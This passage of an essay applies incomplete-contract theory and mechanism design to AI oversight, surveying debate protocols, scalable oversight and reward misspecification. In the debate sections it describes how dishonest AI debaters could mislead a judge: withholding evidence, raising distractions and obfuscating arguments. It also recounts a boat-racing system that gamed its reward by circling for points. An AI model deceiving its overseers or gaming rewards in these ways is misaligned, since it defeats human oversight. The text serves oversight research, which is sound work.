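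If both conditions hold, the parties can replace any contract with a welfare-neutral one that gives them the same expected utilities. Suppose that α₁ and α₂ both equal 1, and that θ has probability p given that either θ or θ′ occurs. In both states, the new contract uses a lottery. With probability p it picks the outcome that the old contract prescribed for θ, and with probability 1 − p it picks the outcome for θ′, renaming the actions where necessary. Each party's expected utility is unchanged, but the contract no longer distinguishes between the states. The lottery works because p does not depend on effort. If it did, no single set of odds would preserve expected utilities both when a party works and when it shirks.

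### When describing the future does matter

Maskin and Tirole give an example in which agent 2 can work or shirk. If he works, state θ occurs, and if he shirks, θ′ occurs. The parties then choose between two actions. The payoffs, with agent 1's first and the cost of working already subtracted from agent 2's, are:

| | First action | Second action |
|---|---|---|
| **θ: agent 2 worked** | 3, 1 | 5, 4 |
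| **θ′: agent 2 shirked** | 0, 2 | 2, 5 |

If the parties could describe the actions in advance, the contract could prescribe the second action if agent 2 works and the first if he shirks. Agent 2 would get 4 from working and 2 from shirking, so he would work, and agent 1 would get 5.

The two states are equivalent, however. In θ, agent 1's payoff is 3 higher for both actions and agent 2's is 1 lower, so their preferences between the actions are the same as in θ′. If the actions are indescribable, any game that leads to the second action in θ must also lead to the second action in θ′. Agent 2 would then get 4 from working and 5 from shirking. Shirking gives him 1 more whatever probabilities the game assigns to the two actions. As in the buyer and seller's game, the cost of past effort is sunk, so it cannot affect what anyone reports.

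A court could help here if the contract had specified what to look for, because the physical actions available after work differ from those available after shirking. In Maskin and Tirole's example, agent 2 produces a widget for agent 1, and working makes high quality more likely but does not guarantee it. The widget is always blue if agent 2 worked and always red if agent 2 shirked, though nobody cares about the color itself.

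The widget's color is ideal evidence of whether agent 2 worked, so if the parties foresee the colors, the contract can pay him only if the widget is blue. He then works and gets the same pay whatever the quality, which suits him if he dislikes risk. If they can't foresee the colors, the contract has to pay him more for high quality than for low, so he may work hard and still be paid less through bad luck. If a court can't verify quality either, the parties can create this pay difference only by sometimes not trading a low-quality widget. No message game can make the parties reveal the color, because it affects nobody's preferences.

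Insurance can fail for a similar reason. In another example, two people face opposite income shocks, so one loses whatever the other gains. One action doubles the shocks and the other cancels them. Before they know who will lose, both would like to agree to always cancel the shocks. Once they know, the loser prefers to cancel them and the winner prefers to double them. If the game's rules cannot identify the canceling action, the outcome can depend only on each person's preferences. The two people prefer different actions in both states, so the game must pick the first person's favorite with the same probability in each state. But that favorite is the canceling action in one state and the doubling action in the other, so the game cannot always cancel the shocks.

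Maskin and Tirole acknowledge that welfare neutrality is "by no means innocuous". Even the standard model of an employee whose pay depends on the firm's profit often violates it. Once the firm has earned the profit, its size need not change what anyone wants, so the contract must describe profit as a measure of performance in advance. They claim only that virtually all the models economists had used to study incomplete contracts satisfy the conditions of Theorem 2. In those models, indescribability does not explain why the contracts are incomplete.

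### Describing a single action

Listing every feasible action would be tedious even after the state is known. Maskin and Tirole avoid most of this work by adding an offer at the start of the game. Agent 1 proposes one action and a payment, and agent 2 accepts or refuses. If she refuses, she pays a small fee to a third party and the agents play the full game.

In the coal example, the mine's owner would offer low-ash coal. If forecast A is true, agent 2 expects to gain 35 from the full game. With a fee of 1, refusing his offer would leave her with 34, so he can charge at most 66 instead of 65. As the fee shrinks, the result approaches the original contract. In equilibrium, one party describes one action and the other accepts, much as in the contract with the inventor. The long list and the penalties are not used in equilibrium.

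Maskin and Tirole suggest another version for cases in which nobody could list all the feasible actions. Agent 1 announces the payoff functions, one action and that action's number. Agent 2 can accept, challenge or pay a small fee to ask a question. She can ask which action another number stands for, or which number another action has, and can then challenge Agent 1's answer. This version needs a stronger form of welfare neutrality, under which the contract gives the same utilities whenever the set of achievable utilities is the same.

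### Forecasting payoffs without foreseeing events

All of these results assume that people who cannot describe the future can still assign probabilities to its payoffs. Maskin and Tirole defend this assumption by noting that their opponents make it too. In the standard theory of ownership, the plant's owner decides whether to buy the mine by comparing the payoffs she expects with and without it. Economists who use this theory therefore cannot also say that she knows too little to write a contract about payoffs. Tirole concludes that for rational parties, contingencies are "at worst" indescribable, never unforeseen.

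This is a good reply to other economists, but it doesn't show that real people can make such forecasts. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies*, use "unforeseen" for possibilities that a person does not think about when making a decision, but might have thought of with more time. These differ from events that the person has considered and given zero probability. For example, merely telling someone "this might or might not happen" can change their decision if the possibility had not occurred to them.

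In an example from Dekel and colleagues, a basketball fan knows that he doesn't know how Vancouver did against Sacramento. But if he has never thought of the league putting a team in Toulouse, he doesn't know whether it will, and he doesn't notice that he doesn't know. Dekel and colleagues show that standard models of knowledge cannot represent this second kind of ignorance. These models use a single list of possible states to describe both the world and what the person thinks possible, but the fan's own list should be shorter. *Object-based unawareness* (Board and Chung, 2022) later developed a formal model that separates what someone is unaware of from what they merely don't know.

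Overlooking events is sometimes harmless. Dekel and colleagues describe a commuter who has never considered roadworks or ambulances but has a good estimate of how long each route takes. Thinking of the possible causes of delay would not change her choice of route. Maskin and Tirole's parties similarly know the payoffs well enough without knowing what will cause them.

But unlike the commuter, who has driven these routes before, a plant's owner has no comparable experience for a coal contract that will run for decades. Tirole himself sees a "serious issue" in how people form probabilities over payoffs when they cannot conceive of the events behind them. He suspects that they reason by analogy with past cases. The two parties will often have different cases in mind, or disagree about how far an analogy holds, so they may not share the same information when they sign.

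Kunimoto (2010), in *Indescribability and its irrelevance for contractual incompleteness*, shows that the irrelevance result still holds if the parties have different information when they trade, provided they had the same information when they signed the contract. If their information differs at both stages, indescribability can matter. Tirole's doubt therefore concerns the signing stage, where shared information matters most for the theorem.

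The forecasts may also leave something out. Suppose neither owner imagined that an impurity could wreck the boiler and cost the plant 500. None of the payoff functions in their contract allows for such a loss. Agent 1 has to announce one of the forecasts they made, so he cannot make a true announcement, and f prescribes no outcome for what has happened. A clause for "anything else" would not solve the problem by itself, because the contract would still need payoffs to determine an outcome. The irrelevance theorem covers events that the parties cannot describe only if their forecasts account for the events' effects.

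Dekel and colleagues also discuss people who know that their picture of the future is incomplete. The economist David Kreps proposed that such people reveal this knowledge by keeping their options open, even when their current forecasts give them no reason to. Dekel and colleagues say in a footnote that it seems unreasonable to assume that these people correctly anticipate their future payoffs, but they suspect that dropping the assumption would have few interesting consequences for contract theory. They had no model of several such people making a contract together.

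It is at least logically possible to understand an event's odds and consequences without being able to describe it. Al-Najjar, Anderlini and Felli (2003), in *Undescribable Contingencies*, compare such events to obscenity, which the American judge Potter Stewart declined to define, saying "I know it when I see it". In their model, each state has infinitely many features, but a contract can mention only finitely many. They construct an event Z that satisfies

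μ(Z | A) = μ(Z) for every event A that a finite description can capture,

where μ denotes probability. No written clause helps to predict Z, although the parties know how likely it is and what it would mean for them. The best contract of this kind can be to promise nothing at all, even if a court could recognize Z after it happened. Constructing such an event requires unusual mathematics, including probabilities that do not obey the standard rule for adding up infinitely many separate events. Al-Najjar and colleagues prove that any model with the properties they want needs these features, which makes it hard to say how often such events arise in practice.

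### A missing theory of bounded rationality

Like Moore and Repullo, Maskin and Tirole present their general games to show what rational people could achieve, not what they should use in practice. Since rational people could achieve so much, they think it makes sense to look for a weaker form of rationality that would explain why real contracts are simpler, though they add that economists had made little progress in modeling one. Maskin similarly concedes that expecting people to foresee their payoffs "may well be too much", and that no useful model of the limits on their foresight seemed to exist.

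They also warn against assuming that all message games are too complicated for ordinary use. Tenure reviews and regulatory hearings are message games, and auctions and options make people reveal what something is worth to them. Yet economists who study "simple" contracts often exclude these mechanisms without saying what makes a contract simple.

Even a good theory of bounded rationality might not fully explain why contracts have gaps. In *More is Less*, Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart point out that parties often leave out events they can foresee and describe. They suggest that a clause about one event can become a reference point when the parties negotiate over another. If the plant's owner gets a discount for high-ash coal, for example, she may feel entitled to a similar discount when some other problem arises. The clause prevents an argument about ash but may make the next negotiation harder,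 so the owners may prefer to leave it out.

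## Does AI debate bring out the truth in the same way?

No message game could make Maskin and Tirole's parties reveal the color of the widget, because the color affected nobody's preferences. The same difficulty arises for every question when an AI system is trying only to win a debate, since winning is better for it than losing whatever the true answer is. Debate looks much like Moore and Repullo's game, but if it brings out the truth, it must do so for a different reason.

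The table compares the two designs. The comparison is an inference from their rules.

| | Message game | AI debate |
|---|---|---|
| **Who knows the state** | Both parties | Both debaters, as far as they can work it out |
| **Who decides** | The contract sets an outcome for every combination of messages, and a court enforces it | A human judge, or a model that predicts the human's verdict |
| **What a challenge is** | Disputing a report, which triggers a fine and a revealing choice | Pointing out a flaw in the opponent's argument |
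| **What a lie costs** | A fine | The debate, if the judge accepts the challenge |
| **What the players want** | Goods and money, and the goods' value depends on the state | To win, in every state |

### The debate game of 2018

In the game that Irving and colleagues defined, two debaters each answer a question q from a set Q. Their answers come from a set A and may be the same. They then take turns making statements s₀, s₁, …, sₙ₋₁ from a set S. The judge sees the question, answers and statements before picking the winner. Only one debater can win, so the game is zero-sum. The debate is needed only for training, and afterwards a system can simply give its answer.

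An example in "AI safety via debate" shows why lying might be harder than refuting a lie. A person asks where to go on vacation. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge sees only the line of argument that each side thinks is strongest, not a full comparison of the two places.

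To find the theoretical limits of debate, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the length of the question. If one debater makes a single statement, this judge can settle any question in NP, the class of questions whose answers are easy to check given the right evidence. If the number of statements can also grow polynomially, optimal play settles every question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no time limit.

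Counting prime numbers shows how this works. Suppose a debater states how many primes there are below 1,048,576 (2²⁰). It must also say how many are in the lower half of that range, which implies a count for the upper half. If its total is false, its count for at least one half is false too, and the opponent says which. The debater then splits that half in two, and so on. After 20 halvings they are arguing about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

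The theorem assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) warns against concluding from it that a human could supervise a model that solves PSPACE problems. The paper argues that any such theory should focus on what the systems can learn.

### Why talk alone cannot track the truth

Suppose the debaters want only to win, they can send the same messages in every state, and the judge's verdict depends only on the transcript. Then the players, moves and payoffs are the same in every state, so the game has the same set of equilibria whichever answer is true.

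Ben-Porath and Lipman (2012) make the general argument in *Implementation with partial provability*. They show that if neither the players' preferences nor the evidence they can present varies across states, no mechanism can implement a rule that picks different outcomes in different states, whatever the equilibrium concept. Their examples are trials and budget decisions, and applying the argument to AI debate is an inference.

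For example, suppose a program is either safe or faulty, and two debaters know which. Debater A always argues that it is safe, and debater B that it is faulty. Each can argue at length or briefly. The judge cannot run the program, and she picks "safe" with these probabilities:

| | B argues at length | B argues briefly |
|---|---|---|
| **A argues at length** | 60% | 80% |
| **A argues briefly** | 30% | 50% |

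Each debater does better by arguing at length, whatever the other does, so the judge picks "safe" 60% of the time whether the program is safe or faulty. She is therefore right 60% of the time if it is safe and 40% if it is faulty. If the two states are equally likely, she is right half the time, which is no better than guessing at random.

Different numbers in the table would not help. Let v be the probability that she picks "safe" in equilibrium, and let p be the probability that the program is safe. She is right with probability

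pv + (1 − p)(1 − v),

which is never more than the larger of p and 1 − p. She would do at least as well by ignoring the debate and always picking the likelier state.

Letting the debaters choose their own answers, as Irving and colleagues do, doesn't help either. If the judge tosses a coin whatever they say, honesty is an equilibrium, but so is lying, because neither affects the chance of winning. And if her way of judging makes "safe" the better answer when the program is safe, it also does so when the program is faulty.

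The designer cannot pay a bonus to whichever debater told the truth unless she knows the truth herself. The clause "pay 14 if quality is high" has the same problem. She cannot use a test pair either, because a debater that wants only to win always prefers the outcome that gives it the better chance of winning, whatever the truth is.

For debate to work, something that affects the game must differ between the states. In the buyer and seller's game, the buyer's preferences differ, since he wants the good at a price of 6 only if its quality is high. A designer can also rely on evidence that is easier to produce when the claim it supports is true, or on a judge who can check part of what the debaters say. AI debate relies on both. Irving and colleagues note that two systems cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin.

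Evidence and checks often go together. Suppose the judge can run the program on one input, and that some input crashes the program if it is faulty but none does if it is safe. The judge can run the input B names and pick "faulty" if the program crashes and "safe" otherwise. She will always be right, provided that B can find a crashing input when one exists. A judge who works out whether a number is prime is also making a check, even though she looks at nothing outside the transcript.

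### Evidence that exists only when it is true

Hard evidence is a message that a person can send only if what it shows is true. Ben-Porath and Lipman write Mᵢ(s) for the set of facts that person i can prove in state s. In their example, someone who can play the piano can prove it by playing a piece. Someone who can't play can only make random noises, which prove nothing because a pianist could make them too. Evidence is often one-sided like this because proving a negative is hard.

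Their condition for implementation is called measurability. In symbols,

if Mᵢ(s) = Mᵢ(s′) for every person i, then f(s) = f(s′).

If preferences are the same in every state, a game can implement a rule only if, whenever the rule gives different outcomes in two states, somebody can prove something in one state that they cannot prove in the other. If there are at least two people, the designer can impose fines, and the stakes are bounded, then for every rule that meets this condition there is a game that implements it in which people move one at a time.

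Their game adapts Moore and Repullo's. To apply it to the faulty program, suppose that a developer knows whether his program is faulty and can show a crashing input if it is. A reviewer also knows the truth but can prove nothing. The verdict is worth at most 50 to either of them. The rules are:

1. The developer claims that the program is safe or that it is faulty.
2. If the reviewer accepts the claim, it becomes the verdict and the game ends.
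3. If she challenges it, the claim still becomes the verdict, but the developer pays 60 if he shows a crashing input and 61 if he doesn't.
4. The reviewer receives 60 if what he shows, or fails to show, contradicts his claim. Otherwise she pays 60.

Suppose the program is faulty and the developer says it is safe. Once the reviewer challenges him, he can no longer change the verdict or avoid paying 60, so he shows the crashing input to save 1. The reviewer foresees this and challenges him. Lying would gain him at most 50 and cost him 60, so he tells the truth in the first place.

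The evidence does what the test pair did in the buyer and seller's game. The developer can show a crashing input at no loss to himself if the program is faulty, but cannot show one if it is safe, and this difference has the same effect as a change in his preferences.

The game still works if the developer can forge evidence, as long as forging it costs him more than the 1 he would save. The designer can make that saving as small as she likes, so any cost of forgery is enough if she knows a positive lower bound for it. This is encouraging for debate, because it may be unrealistic to expect evidence that an AI system cannot fake.

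But an ordinary debate cannot copy these rules exactly, because it is a zero-sum game and cannot make both sides worse off. Under these rules, both the reviewer and the developer pay if she challenges a true claim. In a debate, the judge's check has to show which side is right, so that only the side that is wrong loses.

Ben-Porath and Lipman assume that everyone knows which evidence exists in each state. Banerjee and Chen (2025), in *Implementation with Uncertain Evidence*, study the case in which finding evidence depends partly on chance. In their example, three firms want the right to drill for oil, and a government wants to choose among them according to the size of the deposit. A firm's tests rule out a small deposit 60% of the time if the deposit is large and 40% if it is medium. No test can tell a large deposit from a medium one.

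When the deposit is large, the firms can act as if it were medium. Each firm with a conclusive test presents it only two-thirds of the time, so the government sees a conclusive test 40% of the time, just as it would with a medium deposit. Banerjee and Chen call this a perfect deception. The two states produce different evidence, but no mechanism can distinguish them. To tell them apart, the government needs some evidence that rules out a medium deposit, even if a firm with a large deposit finds it only occasionally.

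The same problem could arise in a debate. A system that can withhold evidence can imitate one that never found any, so the judge cannot assume that a system has a weak case because it presents little evidence.

### When both sides have true things to say

On many questions, neither side can refute the other with a single piece of evidence. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) studies a judge who wants to pick the side with more true arguments but has time to hear only a few from each. The debaters want only to win, and the true state limits which arguments they can make.

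In their main example, a politician wants to know whether past minimum wage increases coincided with higher or lower productivity. She knows that 32 of the 40 increases support one side and 8 support the other, but not which side has the 32. An economist on each side must give her four supporting examples, and she checks all eight. Both economists can easily find four, so she can't tell from this check alone which one is right.

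But suppose she announces in advance that she will favor examples from countries with seven-letter names. This has nothing to do with wages, but it helps whichever economist has more examples to choose from. He can put together 35,960 sets of four, and his opponent only 70.

Heckett and Conitzer's own rule is more elaborate. The politician "highlights" about 0.45% of all possible sets at random, separately for each economist. A highlighted set beats an unhighlighted one, and she randomly picks the winner of each pair of highlighted sets in advance. The stronger side has about 162 highlighted sets on average, and the weaker side usually has none. If both economists know all the historical examples, the stronger one can nearly always find a set that beats anything his opponent has. Heckett and Conitzer prove that the politician can choose the right side at least 99.99% of the time.

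If the economists don't know each other's examples, she can instead rank all the sets at random and pick whoever presents the higher-ranked set. The weaker side then wins with probability 70/(35,960 + 70), or about 0.2%.

These rules need no fines, but they would be awkward to use. The table of winners for the first rule would have about 65 million rows and as many columns, and the politician must commit to it before she hears anything. Deciding whether a perfect rule exists is NP-complete in general, so nobody knows a fast method that works in every case. The rules also find only the side with more true arguments, so they are useful only if that side ought to win.

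In the model in Kovařík and Carey (2019), *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, the debaters see the true state of the world, give answers and argue. The judge then performs one experiment as a check before deciding on the rewards. Kovařík and Carey call a debate truth-promoting if every Nash equilibrium leads to the correct answer in every possible world, which is close to full implementation.

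They also use the fact that in a two-player zero-sum game, each player's expected payoff is the same in every equilibrium. Unlike Moore and Repullo's employees, two debaters with exactly opposed payoffs cannot both prefer one equilibrium to another.

Kovařík and Carey analyze a simple case called feature debate. The world is a long list of features, and in each of N rounds, each debater reveals one to the judge. The model leaves out false claims because the judge can test any one feature and penalize a debater who lied about it. The threat of a test is enough to deter lying, as the threat of a challenge is in a message game.

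If the answer depends on at most N features, the debate is truth-promoting, because an honest debater has time to reveal them all. With one more feature, it can fail to be. Kovařík and Carey construct questions that depend on N + 1 features for which the debate's worst-case error is 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and others for which its average error is one half.

They describe three kinds of difficult question:

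- **One side needs a longer argument.** Suppose a claim is true only if 13 facts all hold, and each has an even chance of holding. In ten rounds, an honest debater can show ten of them. The judge then puts the probability that the claim is true at 1/8, even if all 13 facts hold. The opponent only has to talk about something else.
- **The last fact could always reverse the answer.** If the answer depends on whether an odd or an even number of features are present, the judge learns nothing until she has seen them all.
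- **A distraction takes time to answer.** A dishonest debater can raise an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely solution. Mentioning the problem changes the judge's mind, and the honest debater has to use a round to explain why it doesn't matter.

Debate does better when each argument is an independent piece of evidence, like the pros and cons of a car. Each debater then presents its strongest points, and the order of speaking makes no difference. Kovařík and Carey therefore suggest swapping the order as a test. If the debaters' rewards change a lot, the debate is probably not tracking the truth.

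### Checking a single disputed step

Long arguments are less of a problem if the debaters can narrow their disagreement to a step that the judge can check. The prime-counting debate does this, but Irving and colleagues' theorem allows debaters unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which an honest debater needs only a realistic amount of computation, even if its opponent has no such limit.

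They treat a task as a computation of T steps, some of which ask for a human judgment. In the simplest protocol, debater A writes out the whole computation, debater B points to one step it claims is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. A wins if the step is correct, and B wins otherwise.

The theorem for this protocol assumes that human judgments are always consistent and that the judge can question separate copies of each debater, which cannot coordinate their stories. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this cross-examination. If each question to the human has length l, the costs are:

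- debaters: O(T log T) time,
- judge: O(l log T) time,
- human judgments: O(1).

An honest debater always wins. The notation O(·) means "at most proportional to", so O(1) is a fixed number that does not grow with the task. For example, checking a thousand-page legal contract would take no more human judgments than checking a ten-page one.

A second version works without cross-examination. A describes the state of the computation halfway through, B says which half contains a mistake, and they repeat this on that half until one step remains. The time the judge needs depends on how much memory the computation uses.

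Debate differs most from the buyer and seller's contract in how much an outsider can verify. In these protocols, the judge can verify any one step but doesn't have time to verify them all. A court cannot break the good's value to the buyer into steps and check one of them, so the judge has an easier problem than the court.

Human judgments vary, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a protocol for random answers. In their example, a researcher asks A to review the literature on whether caffeine helps students learn. At each step, A estimates the probability that a human would give a certain answer, such as a probability of 3/4 that a human would say a study has a serious flaw. B can accept the estimate or dispute it, which *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) calls aborting. If B aborts, human raters look at that one study, and A wins if close to three-quarters of them find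 a serious flaw.

If A shades every estimate slightly over a long task, the errors could add up to a wrong final answer even though no single step looks wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that the computation is K-Lipschitz, meaning that changing every human probability by at most δ changes the probability of the final answer by less than Kδ. Under this assumption, the protocol needs O(K²) human judgments. If the correct answer is yes, an honest A wins with probability at least 3/5. If it is no, an honest B limits A's chance of winning to at most 2/5. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result widens the gap between these probabilities.

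The number of judgments is fixed, but it can be large. The protocol calls for 192d² log 100 samples of the disputed step, where d is 150K, which is about 20 million samples for K = 1. A more careful analysis might reduce this figure, but the theorem does not show that a handful of raters would be enough. If K grows in proportion to the length of the task, as it can in the worst case, the protocol does not reduce the number of judgments needed.

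The theorem also requires debaters that can predict human judgments very accurately, and an argument that a human could in principle read from beginning to end. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that models like this one treat human judgments as defining the correct answer, so they count even a judge's systematic mistakes as correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if the human answers some questions incorrectly.

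### Flaws that nobody can find

Recursive debate avoids writing out every step of a long argument. A debater breaks its claim into smaller claims and defends only the one that its opponent picks. This saves work, but it creates the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater breaks a false claim into parts so that both sides know one part must be false but neither can tell which.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with an example from the AI researcher Beth Barnes. In the example, a very large number is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime, divides all the possible factors into intervals, and says that none of the intervals contains a factor. The opponent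 knows that this is false, but to win, it must choose an interval that contains a factor, and do so again each time the debater divides that interval further.

A seller in Moore and Repullo's game needs only to know that the buyer lied, because his choice between the counter-offer and the coin toss will expose him. In recursive debate, a debater who knows that the opponent lied must also find the lie.

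Prover-estimator debate changes the opponent's task. The prover breaks its claim into q smaller claims, and the opponent, called the estimator, only has to say how likely each one is to be true. The prover then picks one and says whether the estimate was too high or too low. They repeat this for d rounds, and a human judges the final claim.

The prover's reward works like a bet. Suppose the estimator gives a claim a 90% chance of being true and the prover says that this is too high. If the human finds the claim false, the prover gains 0.9, and if she finds it true, the prover loses 0.1. If the claim really has a 90% chance of being true, the prover's expected gain is

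0.1 × 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.

The prover profits only if the estimate is wrong in the direction the prover names. The bet works much like a test pair, since "too high" is the better choice in one state and "too low" in the other. Here the judge's check makes the better choice depend on the state, whereas in the contract the buyer's preferences did.

Suppose the prover divides the possible factors into ten intervals, exactly one of which contains a factor. The estimator says that one of the ten claims is false and gives each a 90% chance of being true. It can therefore reject the prover's overall claim without knowing where the factor is. The prover doesn't know either, so its expected gain from the bet is zero whichever interval it picks.

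This protection also lets a dishonest estimator attack a true argument by casting a little doubt on every part of it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the argument is ρ-stable, meaning that if each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong.

One example is a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. The majority changes only if a quarter of the favorable studies are wrong, so the conclusion is stable with ρ = 4, however many studies there are. But if a mathematical proof needs all of its q steps, the chance of an error somewhere can be as high as qε, so ρ equals q, the worst possible value.

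The main theorem has two parts. Assume that an honest prover can break its claim into parts that are stable and that it can answer correctly. It then has a strategy that, on nearly all questions, earns it

expected payoff ≥ 1/ρ^(d+1)

against any estimator. Conversely, for every strategy the prover might use, there is an estimator that limits it to

expected payoff ≤ P(correct)/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where P(correct) is how often the prover's answers are right and η is a small margin. A prover that is right 70% of the time can therefore earn only about 70% of what honesty guarantees. The second part doesn't require stability. If a true argument is unstable, the protocol rejects it, which makes debate less useful but doesn't reward false answers.

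It follows that the prover answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε in every approximate Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the prover chooses its strategy first and the estimator responds as well as it can. Here ε measures how closely the assumptions hold. The order matters because the proof constructs the estimator from the prover's strategy.

The human answers only one question in each debate, but the AI systems may have to do a great deal of work. One debate can take

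O(q · 2^(3q) · n · d³/η²)

calls to the prover's strategies, where n is the length of the question. If the prover splits each claim into ten parts, the factor q · 2^(3q) alone is about 10 billion. The margin η must also be small compared with 1/ρ^(d+1), so the cost rises quickly with ρ and with the number of rounds. The protocol is therefore practical only for arguments that divide into a few parts at a time and do not depend too heavily on any of them.

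The proof shows that a good estimator of limited size exists, but it doesn't give a usable way to find one, because its construction needs access to the true answers. Whether ordinary training would find such an estimator is an empirical question. An earlier version of the paper used a different definition of stability, which led to an error in the main theorem. Three of the current authors found and corrected the error.

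*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of stable problems, and a proof that no protocol can do better on any particular problem without further assumptions about the structure of human judgments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters write mathematical arguments as proofs that a computer can check, and use debate only for less exact claims.

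### Doing without the second debater

*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) criticizes debate for assuming that the two AI models have equal abilities and that one of them is truthful. The second criticism needs some qualification, because honesty is a winning strategy in the theorems above. The designer has to assume that training will find it, not that one model is honest from the start. But if one model is much more capable than the other, the weaker one may miss the flaw that the judge needed to see.

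Complexity theorists have known since the early 1990s that a single untrusted system can prove any PSPACE claim to a much weaker checker by answering its questions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explained that this result fails if the computation consults a black box, which gives answers but cannot be inspected. Human judgment is such a black box. Their method, doubly-efficient debate, adds a second debater to get around the problem.

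*How to Avoid Debate* shows that one system can be enough if either of two conditions holds. The first, which loosely resembles stability, is that the final answer stays the same even if a small fraction of the human judgments are wrong. The second is that the human's answers follow a low-degree polynomial, a simple mathematical pattern. The first condition seems plausible for conclusions that rest on a lot of evidence, but it is hard to see why human judgments would meet the second.

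*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) uses the checker's ability to return an AI model to an earlier point in the conversation and ask it something else. The model has no record of what it said before the rewind, so it cannot adjust its new answer to fit. The aim is an efficient proof system that works with black-box AI models and does not require any of them to be truthful.

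## Can AI systems report what their designers failed to foresee?

The owners of the power plant and the coal mine could not list every impurity in their contract, and people who train AI systems have a similar problem. In reinforcement learning, designers write a reward function, which scores what the system does, and train the system to earn a higher score. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that a reward function is an incomplete contract. For example, OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it scored in a boat-racing game. The system learned to go in circles, hitting the targets that gave points, and never finished the race.

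A complete contract would give the right reward for every action in every state. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that reward functions fall short of this for much the same reasons as contracts do. Designers cannot think of everything, and covering each further case takes time and money. Current training methods cannot teach some of what designers want, much as courts cannot verify some facts. Designers may also leave gaps on purpose and plan to revise the reward once they know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore call misspecified rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

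In Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main example, a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and earns a reward for each box. Later, a vase of water stands in its path, and the robot ignores it because the reward function doesn't include vases. A human mover whose contract mentions only boxes would walk around the vase, because she knows that if she broke it she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. Law and custom supply the terms her contract leaves out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI systems that can likewise predict which actions a community would condemn.

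### The hopeful argument

The irrelevance theorem suggests another solution. If rational parties lose nothing by being unable to describe the future, perhaps AI designers don't need to describe it either. The argument would run as follows:

1. Designers cannot list every situation that an AI system will meet, but they can say how good or bad the possible results would be.
2. When an unlisted situation arises, a capable system can describe it and the actions available.
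3. The overseer can understand the description, check which actions are possible and tell what each is worth to her.
4. A game of announcements and challenges makes truthful description the system's best strategy.
5. Designers therefore lose nothing by leaving the situation out of their instructions.

This argument is an inference from Maskin and Tirole's theorem, and nobody seems to have made it in print. The economics and game theory research agenda of AISI's Alignment Project raises the question but doesn't give this answer. On mechanisms that still work when a system has abilities nobody anticipated, AISI refers readers to Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, who cite Maskin and Tirole only as a source on why some contingencies stay out of contracts.

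Other papers do not make this argument either. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) says that the implications of incomplete contracting for aligning large language models "remain underexplored". In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) develop a theory of mechanisms for AI agents whose aims and abilities are unknown. But the designer in their model knows every action and state that could arise, so nothing is unforeseen. They also leave robust full implementation to future work. In *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) discuss the irrelevance theorem but argue for the opposite conclusion.

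*Will AI Agents Make the Perfect Contract*, a commentary from the think tank AEI, reports a result by Corrao, Flynn and Sastry that casts doubt on whether AI systems will write complete contracts in advance. Even tiny costs of foreseeing events and drafting clauses can make an incomplete contract the best choice, however high the stakes.

### What designers must still foresee

The irrelevance theorem covers only events whose effects the parties included in their forecasts. A contract that doesn't depend on such forecasts would avoid this limit. AISI points to a 2015 result by the economist Gabriel Carroll about an employer who doesn't know everything her agent can do. Her best contract is linear. If it pays him a tenth of the profit, for example, any idea that earns him $1 also earns her $9, including ideas she didn't foresee.

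But Carroll assumes that the agent cannot severely harm the employer, for example through sabotage. AISI does not want to assume this about AI systems. The actions that designers fail to foresee may include the most harmful ones, and neither a linear contract nor a forecast that omits such harm protects against them.

### The overseer as party and judge

A person who oversees an AI system doesn't fit well into the role of either a party or the court in Maskin and Tirole's model. Both parties know what every action is worth to each of them, while the court knows none of this and has no stake in the result.

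Suppose she is a party, like the plant's owner, and the AI system takes the place of the mine's owner. The system announces what each action would be worth to her, and she corrects any false announcement, which she can do only if she already knows the true value. Suppose the system claims that a new drug is worth 50 to her. Its true value to her is -20, because of a side effect that appears years later, but she finds the claim plausible. If the game offers her either the drug for free or 30 in cash, she takes the drug, and her choice seems to confirm the claim. The test reveals her belief about the drug's value, and such beliefs are always correct in Maskin and Tirole's model.

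Kunimoto's extension to parties with different information doesn't solve this problem. It concerns whether the parties would do better if they could describe the future. They may do no better, even when ignorance leaves them with a poor result whether or not they can describe it.

Now suppose she is the court and the parties are two AI systems, which may both know about the side effect. The theorem guarantees the right payoffs only to the systems, because a court has no payoffs in the model. If the systems care only about winning, she needs evidence or something she can check, as in any debate.

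A user who judges the agent may also have a reason to judge unfairly. If she gets a refund whenever the agent acts against her wishes, she can gain by misstating them. Maskin and Tirole's game tests both parties, but if one of them also decides the disputes, nobody can enforce the result against her. An outsider could judge instead, but would know even less about what the user wants.

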